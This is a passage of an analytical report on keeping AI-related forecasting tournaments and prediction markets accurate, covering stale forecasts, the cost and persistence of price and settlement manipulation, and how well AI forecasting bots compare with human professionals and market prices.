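Losing nearly all of the specialists or nearly all of the generalists probably does the most harm. For example, 20 specialists and 20 generalists whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each group and 0.2 between the groups count as 2.8 independent forecasters. If ten people leave each group, the remaining 20 count as 2.7, but if all 20 specialists leave, the remaining 20 count as only 1.9. Both groups have recently underestimated AI, so the correlation between them may be well above 0.2, in which case a tournament gains less from having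 both. Averaging also cannot remove a bias they share, however many forecasters take part.

For questions about capabilities a year or more ahead, losing specialists therefore reduces accuracy more than losing other forecasters, especially if the specialists track the benchmarks. Forecasts on AI questions have only a small advantage over guessing. Metaculus has reported a Brier score of 0.207 on its yes/no AI questions, against 0.25 for always answering 50%. The loss of 0.007 calculated above for five independent people would remove about a sixth of that advantage.

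Nobody can yet tell whose departure would make forecasts on the most distant questions less accurate. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the questions that had resolved was almost unrelated to their forecasts of long-term catastrophe, so a tournament operator can't use short-term scores to decide which long-term forecasts to trust.

### Forecasts that go stale

Members who lose interest rarely withdraw their forecasts, and an old forecast can reduce accuracy more than a missing one. On the website that Budescu and Chen studied, 90% of forecasters never changed their first answer.

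Suppose 30 people each give a 40% chance that a laboratory will release a model within 100 days. After 80 days it has not, and if a release was equally likely on each day, the chance has dropped to about 10%. Twelve of the forecasters update to 10%, but the other 18 have stopped visiting the site. The unweighted median is still 40%, which adds about 0.09 to the expected Brier score, more than ten times the loss from the five independent people. If the 18 had withdrawn their forecasts, the median would be 10%.

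Weighting recent forecasts more heavily fixes this once the 12 new forecasts hold more than half of the total weight. But *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* explains that on Metaculus, a forecast loses weight according to how many newer forecasts there are, not how old it is. If everyone stops updating, the old forecasts keep their weight indefinitely, so the rule works worst on questions that people have abandoned.

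The Good Judgment Project instead discarded old forecasts, choosing the cut-off that had worked best in earlier seasons. For ordinary teams it kept only the most recent 20% of forecasts on each question. For superforecasters it kept 53% or 73%, depending on the averaging method, probably because they updated so often that fewer of their forecasts were out of date. Discarding forecasts loses little accuracy if the errors are correlated. With a correlation ρ of 0.3, 100 forecasters are equivalent to 3.3 independent ones, and the most recent 20 are equivalent to 3.0.

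The loss of accuracy is greater if the people who stopped updating were the ones who knew most. On a question such as when artificial general intelligence will arrive, a specialist's careful forecast from three months ago may be better than 20 casual ones from this week, but weighting by recency would gradually reduce its influence to almost nothing. On a question with a close deadline, the casual forecasts are more likely to be right, because the passing of time is important evidence. An operator can choose a different recency cut-off for each kind of question by testing several cut-offs on past questions.

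Outdated forecasts may also partly explain why the top five members on Metaculus did poorly. A group of five produces few updates, so its median can be weeks old while the crowd's median follows the news. To tell whether outdated forecasts or lost knowledge reduced a tournament's accuracy, its operator can recalculate the combined forecast, excluding each departed member's forecast from the day they last updated it onward. If the score returns to its earlier level relative to an outside forecast, the outdated forecasts caused the decline. If the score stays worse, the tournament has lost knowledge that the remaining members don't have.

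## Testing whether a thin market can be manipulated

When skilled traders leave a market, it loses the people most likely to notice a false price and trade against it. Someone might create a false price on purpose. For example, an AI lab's supporter might buy contracts on the launch of its next model to make the launch look certain, and accept the likely loss as the cost of publicity. How long the false price lasts depends on how much it costs to move the price and whether anyone can earn enough by reversing it.

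### What a push costs in an LMSR market

For an LMSR, the automatic market maker whose depth depends on b, both amounts are easy to calculate. Buying Yes contracts until the price rises from p0 to p1 costs

cost = b × ln((1 − p0) ÷ (1 − p1))

With b at $100, raising the price from 50% to 70% costs $51.08 and buys 84.7 contracts. If the true chance is 50%, those contracts are worth $42.36 on average, so the manipulator's expected loss is $8.72.

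Anyone who knows the true chance is 50% can return the price to that level by buying 84.7 No contracts for $33.65. The contracts are worth $42.36 on average, so the buyer expects to earn the same $8.72, but has a 50% chance of losing the full $33.65. If finding out the true chance costs more than $8.72, a newcomer has no financial reason to do it, and the false price stays.

The first three columns of the table assume that b is $100 and the true chance is 50%. The last column shows how much an operator would have to risk for the corrector to expect a $60 profit. In a yes/no market that opens at 50%, the operator can lose at most 0.69 × b.

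| Push from 50% to | Cost of the push | Corrector's expected profit | Operator's maximum loss if the corrector is to earn $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $10.54 | $0.50 | $8,280 |
| 60% | $22.31 | $2.04 | $2,040 |
| 70% | $51.08 | $8.72 | $480 |
| 80% | $91.63 | $22.31 | $190 |
| 90% | $160.94 | $51.08 | $80 |

If a push is half as large, a trader earns about a quarter as much by correcting it, so small pushes are the least likely to be corrected. For a newcomer to earn $60 by correcting a five-point push, whoever funds the market would have to risk more than $8,000. A regular trader who already follows the question needs no new research and may correct the push for a profit of 50 cents. Losing regular traders can therefore leave small false moves uncorrected, even if those traders never placed a large bet.

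A manipulator who keeps pushing the price is easier to deal with. If a corrector returns the price to 50% every day and the manipulator raises it to 70% again, the manipulator expects to lose about $262 over 30 days. The corrector would recover the cost of $60 of research after seven rounds, but can't know in advance how many rounds there will be.

### Reading the cost from an order book

On Polymarket or Kalshi, the cost of pushing the price depends on the orders already waiting to be filled. Suppose the true chance is again 50%, the best bid is 48 cents, and sellers offer 100 Yes contracts at 52 cents, 200 at 54 and 1,000 at 57. Buying the first 300 costs $160 and raises the lowest ask to 57 cents. The manipulator then bids 55 cents for 500 more. Together, the purchase and the bid raise the midpoint between the best bid and the lowest ask from 50% to 56%.

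The manipulator loses an average of $10 on the first 300 contracts, which goes to the sellers who had already posted offers. Someone who sells the manipulator 500 contracts at 55 cents earns $25 on average. If nobody does, the false price costs the manipulator $10 on average.

The price Polymarket displays can move without a trade, because it is the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask. If the bid is 34 cents and the ask is 40, someone who bids 39 cents for a few contracts raises the displayed price from 37% to 39.5%, and pays nothing unless another trader sells to them. Anyone who quotes a price from a thin market should check how many contracts are available at the best bid and ask.

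In *Building the truth machine*, Andrew Hall describes how he and Elliot Paschal estimated the money needed to move the price of each political contract on Kalshi and Polymarket by five cents. They call a market "fragile" if the amount is small and "reportable" if it is large, and Hall advises news outlets not to report prices from fragile markets. Only 1.3% of the political markets were reportable. The estimates may be too low, because some traders run programs that place orders only after the price moves.

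Hall doesn't give a dollar threshold, and the right one depends on how much someone could gain from a false price. A cost of $500 would stop most pranksters, but probably not a company about to raise money.

If the price is near 50 cents, an operator can also estimate b by dividing Hall's figure by 0.105. If moving the price five cents takes $400, the book is about as deep as an LMSR with a b of $3,800. Someone who pushed the price 20 points would then lose about $330 on average, if orders further from the current price are equally plentiful. Correctors and the sellers whose offers were already waiting would share that money.

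### When a manipulator makes prices more accurate

The profit from correcting false prices also supports an argument that manipulators help. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, added to Kyle's model a trader who is willing to lose money to move the price toward a private target. The other traders don't know the target, but they allow for its average value, so that average has no effect on prices. Greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate, because the manipulator's unpredictable orders raise informed traders' profits, which leads more people to pay for research.

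The earlier example of Kyle's model, with noise trading of 1,000 contracts and research costing $60, gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Three informed traders entered, because a fourth would have earned only $50. Suppose a manipulator arrives whose orders are as unpredictable as all the noise trading combined. Total noise rises to about 1,414 contracts, so a fourth informed trader would now earn $71 and enters. The remaining share of the initial variance then falls from a quarter to a fifth.

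In the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson separates two claims that critics tend to confuse. The first is that a manipulator who buys raises the price. The second is that, if "most anyone can play", the known possibility of manipulation makes prices more accurate when averaged over everything a manipulator might want, because it attracts people who expect to win the manipulator's money.

That condition often fails in AI markets. If no fourth trader can enter the market above, the three already there have to place orders 1.4 times as large to keep the price as accurate as before. Traders with little money or a limit on their positions can't do that, so the price becomes less accurate. Insider-trading rules and country blocks also keep out many of the people who could tell when a market on a model release is mispriced.

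The argument also assumes that traders suspect manipulation. If they mistake the manipulated price for new information, they may follow it instead of betting against it. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets with large, biased traders. These traders shifted prices temporarily, in proportion to their share of the money in the market. The distortion was larger and lasted longer when the other traders followed the crowd or learned slowly.

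### Laboratory and historical tests

Laboratory experiments support both sides. In a 2006 experiment, Hanson, Oprea and David Porter found that manipulators did not make prices less accurate. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) explain in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* that the other traders expected biased orders and discounted them. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues asked uninformed people to forecast an asset's value from market prices alone, and gave some traders a reason to sway those forecasts. Those traders tried to manipulate prices. Hanson's post cites laboratory work as confirming that manipulators can't reduce accuracy.

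In a later experiment, however, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that manipulators with plenty of money and no aim except manipulation could destroy a laboratory market's ability to combine information, and mislead people who relied on its prices. The two results are compatible if the outcome depends on how much money the manipulators have compared with everyone else. A thin market is closer to the conditions in which manipulation worked, because one person can easily have more money than all the other traders are willing to risk.

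Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied real and alleged attacks on election markets over more than a century. They searched newspapers for accusations of manipulation in New York's betting markets. On the Iowa Electronic Markets, one of them carried out the attacks, choosing at random which candidate to support.

| Market | Attack | Time for the price to recover |
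|---|---|---|
| New York betting, 1880–1944 | 19 alleged manipulations | Usually days, apparently longer in local races |
| Iowa Electronic Markets, 2000 | 11 trades totalling $3,116 | Half in two hours, the rest within 12 |
| TradeSports, 13 September 2004 | Price of a Bush victory fell 13 points in 14 minutes | About 45 minutes |
| TradeSports, 15 October 2004 | The same price fell 44 points in three minutes | About three minutes |

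The Iowa recovery times are averages. Prices took about a day to recover from trades late in the campaign, and from trades in two related markets at once, which look more like trades by someone with real information.

Rhode and Strumpf conclude that manipulating such markets for long is difficult and expensive. But all of them were large, with many traders who disagreed with each other, which are among the features they say may have protected these markets. Bettors staked the equivalent of $158 million (in 2000 dollars) in New York in 1916, and the 2004 TradeSports contract attracted more than $15 million. The slower recovery in New York's local races is a better guide to thin markets.

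A brief manipulation can also achieve its purpose. The October 2004 attack used about $20,000 and got into *The Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. Journalists can protect themselves by quoting the day's average price. A price that is 44 points too low for six minutes lowers a 24-hour average by only about 0.2 points.

### The experiment on 817 Manifold markets

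*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) provides the best evidence on small markets. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to three groups. They pushed the price up by five percentage points in one group and down by five in another, and left the third alone. The markets had 27 traders on average, and many of the questions were about AI.

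The pushes created a 10-point gap between the first two groups. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so more than half of it lasted two months. By then 46 of the markets had settled, and the gap in the remaining markets was 5.9 points.

Some markets recovered faster than others. The table shows how much of the 10-point gap remained after a week.

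| Characteristic | Gap if present or above the median | Gap if absent or below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Any trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points |
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| Total trading volume | 6.9 | 8.1 |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the difference for total volume could easily be chance. Rasooly and Rozzi also didn't assign these characteristics at random, so something else about the busier markets may explain their recovery. Still, an operator looking for a warning sign should check whether anyone has traded recently, because a market with a large total volume may have been abandoned months ago.

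Prices recovered faster on questions that were also on Metaculus, which fits the researchers' explanation of why pushes last. A trader who has no other source may treat the market price as evidence and move their own estimate towards it. In simulations where traders relied entirely on the price, it never recovered. Showing a forecast from outside the market next to the price would be an easy defence, because it would give traders a reason to disagree with it.

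The small reward for correcting the prices may explain as much as learning does. The researchers excluded any market where the push would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency, then worth about $2. If the true chance was 50%, someone who reversed a $2 push from 50% to 55% could expect to earn about 10 cents. Manifold lets almost anyone trade, but that was evidently not enough to bring in people to correct the prices.

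In a follow-up with larger stakes, Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices up or down by four points in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, spending $15.72 per market on average. Prices recovered somewhat faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was too small to show whether the difference was real. On each of the next six days, prices were still higher, on average, in the markets pushed up than in those pushed down.

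These results are consistent with the historical ones. A sudden 44-point fall in a heavily traded election market is conspicuous and offers a large profit to anyone who reverses it, whereas a five-point move in a market with 27 traders looks plausible and offers almost no profit. The smaller move would also be very hard to detect afterwards from Brier scores. The experiment may understate the danger, since a real manipulator could push the same market repeatedly.

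### Changing the settlement instead of the price

A manipulator can also rig the result that determines what the contract pays. Traders who correct the price are no defence against this, because if they learn that the result will be rigged, an accurate price will reflect the rigged result.

Dai and colleagues documented a case of manipulation involving a Polymarket contract on whether Bitcoin would be higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. After the contract launched on 12 February 2026, net orders on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds of the windows, and the price then partly reversed. They treated the tenth of windows with the most unusual late orders as manipulated. A side with at least a 90% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time in ordinary windows, but 34% of the time when late orders pushed the price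 against it.

The researchers identified 821 wallets as likely manipulators, which together made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows. The dollar figure is probably too high, because they picked these wallets by their profits and some may have been lucky.

In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and it soon set the averaging period to the final 60 seconds. In the 79 days before the change, wallets identified in the same way had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows. In the 79 days after it, they made $8,000. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because some of the earlier profits came from luck. But the unusual orders on Binance also mostly disappeared, which is good evidence that averaging reduced manipulation.

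### AI questions settled by a leaderboard or a company

Polymarket settles its markets on which company has the best AI model using the leaderboard of Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?*, the winner is the company in first place when Polymarket checks the leaderboard. If a tie survives the earlier tie-breaks, alphabetical order decides, so Google would beat xAI. A few votes could therefore decide a close race.

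*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports an offline simulation in which about a thousand votes were enough to change Chatbot Arena's ranking if the site had no protection against bots and similar abuse. The researchers then worked with the site's developers to add defences, so the same attack would presumably be harder now.

Bettors have only a modest incentive to manipulate thin markets on AI models. Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20* (2026) shows about $8,100 of trading across four models. Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17 style control off* (2026) shows $67,000 across 25 contracts, and Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* shows $89,000 from 378 traders. A winner's profit comes from other people's stakes, so rigging one of these markets would probably earn thousands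 of dollars. But the same leaderboard settles many markets, so an attacker could bet on several at once. A laboratory might also want first place for its marketing, even if nobody there bets.

Averaging would help less here than it did with Bitcoin, because a false vote stays in the ranking until someone finds and removes it, whereas a pushed Bitcoin price falls back within seconds. A better rule would be to use the ranking on the stated date but wait a week or two before paying out, so that the leaderboard's operators could remove suspicious votes first. The market could also split the payout when the top two models are within the margin of error, which would make a handful of votes worth much less.

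In markets on company announcements, outsiders can move the price cheaply but have little influence over the outcome. They can't make a laboratory release a model, although staff can delay a launch. Staff may not use what they know to correct a false price, so it can last until the announcement or the deadline.

Unclear rules add another risk. Hall recounts that a Polymarket contract on the end of a US government shutdown settled on the date when a government website changed, not when the president signed the bill, so traders who had correctly forecast the politics lost. A contract on a model's release needs to state whether a limited preview counts. Otherwise, the laboratory could decide the result by choosing what to call the release.

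No one appears to have publicly documented anyone manipulating an AI prediction market to mislead people or to profit from a rigged settlement. The known examples are Rasooly and Rozzi's experiments, which pushed prices in some AI markets among others, and the simulated attack on the leaderboard. The suspicious bets on OpenAI's releases look like insider trading, which moves a price towards the truth. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that these markets are safe, because a small attempt to push the price looks the same in the public record as an honest mistake.

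### Testing a particular market

An operator can combine these findings into a test:

1. Measure the cost of moving the price by five points in each direction every hour for a week, and use the lowest figure. Dai and colleagues found that manipulated windows fell disproportionately at night and at weekends, when less money was waiting on Binance.
2. Estimate what a corrector would earn from a 5-point and a 20-point push, and compare this with the cost of researching the question from scratch.
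3. Count the traders who have corrected this kind of market before, are still active and may legally trade in it. If there are none, assume that a newcomer would have to do the research.
4. Find past moves of at least five points that followed one person's trades and no news. Record how much of each move was left after an hour, a day and a week.
5. List who can influence the result or the source that settles the contract, and what each of them could earn from it.

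The platform's operator can also repeat Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, after telling users that some trades will be random. With 40 markets, half pushed up five points and half pushed down five, the gap between the two groups after a week could be measured to within roughly three to five points if prices vary as they did on Manifold. That is precise enough to tell a full recovery from none, but not to show which kinds of AI market recover faster.

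Trading to create a false price on a real-money exchange may break its rules or the law, so outsiders shouldn't run such a test without the exchange's permission. US law requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", so it's reasonable to ask Kalshi how it decided that a market on a leaderboard meets this standard.

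## Checking whether AI bots forecast well enough to replace people who left

An operator who has lost forecasters can try to replace them with bots, which are cheap and can answer every question on a platform. By late 2026, a team of the best bots was about as accurate as a team of professionals on short-term questions. Most bots were still less accurate than the price in an active market. So how well a bot can replace someone depends on what that person contributed.

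### How a bot makes a forecast

Metaculus runs dozens of simple bots to compare language models. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, they generally work like this:

1. The program searches for recent news on the question and collects summaries of the articles.
2. It gives a language model the question, the settlement rules, the summaries and today's date. The instructions tell the model to note how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way each for the event to happen and not to happen. They add that the world usually changes slowly. The model ends with a probability.
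3. The program repeats step 2 until it has five answers, because a model's answers vary from run to run.
4. It combines the five into one forecast.

Some bot makers then correct for their bot's past errors. If its forecasts have been too extreme, they can multiply the log-odds by a number below 1, such as 0.8, which turns a forecast of 10% into about 15%. Bot makers who answered a Metaculus survey disagreed about whether such corrections help.

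The most competitive bots do more research than Metaculus's simple bots. GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, uses several research services in parallel and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question. A system from the company Cassi AI splits each question into sub-questions, filters out irrelevant and outdated articles, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and makes the final forecast. This extra work now gives bots an advantage. One of Metaculus's simple bots won the tournament in early 2025, but the best of them came 18th in spring 2026.

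In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten describes asking a bot from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. The bot took five minutes and cost $8. It gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources. A rival bot gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. At $8 a forecast, updating 100 questions every week for a year would cost about $42,000.

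### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

From 7 January to 15 April 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions on Metaculus. The bots had 90 minutes to answer each question. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus had picked for their records on the site, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each one and could read and discuss each other's forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the bots. Metaculus ranked the bots on the questions the professionals did not answer and combined the best ten into a team.

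The score for each yes/no question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. A negative score means the bots were less accurate. The last column converts each average score into the probability the bots would have assigned to an outcome that the professionals put at 70%.

| Round | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
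|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

Wilson published the summer result on 1 December 2026, and it is close to a tie. The spring result was also statistically indistinguishable from a tie, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The interval implies that 99 questions are enough to reliably detect only a gap of about five points or more, which is like giving 67% where the professionals gave 70%.

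In spring, the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots did better on numeric questions and worse on yes/no and multiple-choice questions, although there were few questions of each type.

In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals' team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in spring, but only four did in summer. An operator who replaces several people with one bot can therefore expect worse forecasts than the headline results suggest.

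### Bots against superforecasters on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a benchmark called ForecastBench to compare AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from data series such as stock prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

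The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked highest among the AI systems but behind the superforecasters overall. If it were as accurate as they were, luck alone would leave it at least this far behind about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16.

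This came sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute had expected. Earlier in the year, its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had reported that superforecasters were 0.017 Brier points ahead and projected parity for November.

The comparison uses forecasts that the superforecasters made once, in July 2024. The newest systems answered entirely different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Good Judgment Project's research supports its point about teams.

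The comparison also puts the AI systems at a disadvantage in one respect. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that it sets a single AI against the median of a group of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one member. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but it does not appear to have published any results by early December.

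### Why the two comparisons differ

The type of question explains some of the difference. Dataset questions suit bots because programs can quickly look up long data series and calculate how often something has happened. In July, 17 systems were ahead of the superforecasters on these questions in the institute's preliminary rankings. People write Metaculus's questions, and more of them concern one-off events. Good Judgment argues that some of ForecastBench's market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

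Access to other people's forecasts matters more. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how much seeing that price helps. The scores below are for market questions in August 2026, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| The institute's basic language models, without the price | 51.5 |
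| The same kind of models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price without changing it | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The basic models did little better than always answering 50% when they weren't given the market price, and worse than copying the price when they were. They lack the leading bots' research tools, so their results understate how well bots forecast. But the leading bots' scores may also depend heavily on market prices. Some anonymous systems near the top gave forecasts within half a point of the market price on more than 40% of questions.

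If informed traders leave a market and its price becomes a less accurate forecast, a bot that starts from that price becomes less accurate too. An operator therefore needs to know how accurate the bot is when it can't see the crowd forecast it is supposed to improve.

Picking the best bot after seeing the results can also make bots look better than they are. In spring, the top Metaculus bots' average scores had a margin of error of about four points either way. If 100 equally good bots entered and their luck were independent, the best would score about five points above its true level. Metaculus avoids this in its main comparison by choosing its bot team on one set of questions and scoring it on another.

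The Metaculus Cup, a contest of about 50 questions open to both people and bots, has no such safeguard. A bot from the company Preseen came third in the spring. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer contest on 20 August, including first. Another Preseen bot had dropped to 40th partway through the summer. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares such contests to exhibition matches.

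In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's own simple bots placed 33rd against 1,130 ordinary members. It also placed 33rd against the 54 members who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is slightly below the middle.

### Bots against market prices

A market price is harder to match than a typical member's forecast, and most bots fail to match it. Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts, nearly all from AI systems, on ForecastBench's market questions and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The test is demanding because the forecasters had seen only a price from ten days earlier. But even that older price was at least as accurate as three-quarters of the systems on the leaderboard.

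Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median were the two sets of forecasts that appeared to beat the later price, by 0.022 and 0.017 Brier points respectively. Among 527 forecasters, one or two could do this by luck. Dominus takes these two more seriously because other people had singled them out beforehand, though the superforecasters' result is based on only 57 market questions.

Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, tested bots that couldn't see the price. They chose 150 questions that were open on Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026 and recorded what four search services returned for each question every two days. After the questions closed, they gave language models the recorded search results in order, with any mention of the question's market price removed. These are the scores of the last forecasts on the 144 settled questions:

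| Forecaster | Brier score with search results | Brier score without them |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.176 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 | 0.260 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 | 0.300 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 | 0.258 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 | 0.279 |

GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out after the questions settled, scored 0.208. Without search results, every model did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, so the bots' entire advantage over guessing came from the research step.

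The bots' average forecast was as well calibrated as the market's but only about half as good at separating events that happened from those that didn't. The bots nearly matched the market on ordinary sports bets, and almost all of the gap came from other questions, such as ones about album sales and awards. When the bots did much worse than the market, missing public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading the evidence did. For one album, all four search services returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales. Traders were almost certain that it would sell more than 50,000, and it sold 61,000. Sales trackers had information that was missing from the articles the bots could find.

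These bots were much simpler than Cassi's system, so the best bots probably come closer to the market's accuracy. But combining the models' forecasts with the price didn't improve on the price alone, which suggests the bots added little the traders didn't already know. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 25 rounds of ForecastBench. There, superforecasters added far more than the models, although only one round included them.

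Tao and colleagues' bots also made no significant profit from betting against the price, but some elaborate bots evidently do. One founder told Alexander that his bot had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. A bot can scan hundreds of markets a week and bet only where it finds a clear mistake in the price, so it can make money even if its average forecast is worse than the average price. The founder doubted he could repeat this, because his bot had already made the easiest profits and now faced competition from similar bots.

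The 0.176 score came from markets that still had their informed traders. If those traders left, the price could become less accurate than a bot that didn't rely on it. For the simple bots above to be more accurate, the market's score would have to worsen by about 0.04, as it would if the price were off by 20 percentage points on every even-odds question. A bot could therefore be a useful fallback in a badly depleted market, even though it can't improve one that still has its informed traders.

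### Whether bots do as well on AI questions

No published study appears to compare bots and people on AI questions alone. Metaculus's tournaments include some AI questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for an IPO by 15 March 2026, but its published analyses don't report separate scores for them.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models on 3,000 settled Polymarket questions without giving them search results. On questions that settled after mid-2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, against 0.216 for always giving the overall rate of Yes outcomes. On the science and technology questions in that group, they scored 0.159 to 0.190. This is weak evidence that bots aren't especially bad at technology questions, because there were fewer than 100 such questions and they covered much more than AI.

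Bots seem to forecast AI progress badly. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI superforecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI published its solution in September. A 5% event sometimes happens, but Alexander describes the forecast as part of a yearly pattern of underestimating AI. The advice in Metaculus's instructions that the world usually changes slowly may contribute to such errors. That advice suits most political questions but not benchmark scores that have been rising quickly.

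Alexander also asked bots from FutureSearch and Preseen for the chance that the US and China would sign a treaty to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%. He didn't trust these answers, because the bots had built their track records on a different kind of question. Nobody can yet score forecasts like these, so an operator has no more reason to trust the bots on them than to trust the people who left.

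Many questions about AI policy are conditional, such as whether a law would delay the next model if it passed. Alexander writes that the Forecasting Research Institute found in tests about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers there think the systems have improved since then but still do worse than top superforecasters.

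Bots forecasting a laboratory's next model are limited mainly by the information they can find. They can check news, documentation and past release dates every hour, but they can't see an internal launch schedule. Building a bot on the laboratory's own model doesn't help, because a publicly sold model doesn't have access to its developer's current plans. De Neufville notes that bots also sometimes fail to read public pages that people can read, particularly those that use JavaScript. If a live leaderboard is such a page, a bot may be forecasting from an old news report about the rankings.

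### Testing a bot before relying on it

General benchmarks leave enough doubt about AI questions that an operator should run a trial on its own platform:

1. Fix the model, the instructions and the search service in advance. To compare several bots, choose the best on one set of questions and score it on another.
2. Use only questions that are still open. Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the questions had settled, using filters meant to exclude later pages. With one service, the results effectively gave away the outcome of 92% of the questions, and Gemini's Brier score was 0.080 instead of 0.224. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, reported a statistical tie with superforecasters, but the ForecastBench questions they used had already settled.
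3. Hide the platform's own forecast from the bot, along with market prices for the same question.
4. Record the bot's forecast and the remaining members' forecast at the same moment, and calculate the gap between their Brier scores.
5. Compare that gap with the one between the departed members and everyone else before they left. If they beat the others by 0.02 and the bot beats them by 0.005, the bot replaces about a quarter of the lost advantage.
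6. Keep separate scores for model releases, leaderboards, benchmarks and policy, because a good average can hide a failure on one of them.

If scores vary as they did on Metaculus in spring, the trial needs about 100 questions to detect a gap of five points and about 650 to detect a gap of two. The choice of search service may also matter as much as the choice of model. In Tao and colleagues' test, switching the service changed one model's score by up to 0.043, while the four models differed by 0.027. But Metaculus found no clear difference between services in its own tests.

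### Which departures a bot can make good

Members with average skill are the easiest to replace, since even a simple bot performs about as well as a typical active member. A team of good bots can also replace much of the general skill of professionals, such as knowing how often similar events have happened and reading the rules carefully. The evidence for this covers questions that settle within a few months and is weaker for AI milestones years away.

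Bots can also take over from members who kept their forecasts up to date. A bot can lower its forecast every day as a deadline approaches without a release, which inactive members fail to do. Bots are less reliable at interpreting news. Tao and colleagues found that models' forecasts didn't become more accurate as the event approached. When a model had no record of its earlier forecasts, its updates nearly doubled in size and went in the same direction as the market's only half the time. Keeping notes made the updates smaller and raised the agreement to 59%, which is a reason to choose a bot that keeps them.

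Bots may correct errors in a thin market that people would ignore, because bot forecasts cost less. In the earlier LMSR example, reversing a 20-point push had an expected profit of $8.72, which would not cover $60 of human research. It would just cover an $8 bot forecast if the bot correctly put the chance at 50%, but smaller pushes would still go uncorrected.

A specialist is harder to replace. A bot can find a benchmark's published scores, but it may not learn of errors in the answer key that a specialist found by working through the questions and never wrote down. A bot also can't replace a laboratory employee who knows the release date. At best, it can match a well-informed outsider, who might give a 40% chance of a release this month when the employee knows the launch is on Thursday.

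## Checking what bots do to the combined forecast once they join

A bot that forecasts as well as a professional can still add little to a group's combined forecast. Averaging can't cancel mistakes that forecasters share, and bots built on the same language model tend to make the same mistakes. Bots can also resubmit forecasts that the platform has already published, and bots that trade in a market change how much other traders can earn.

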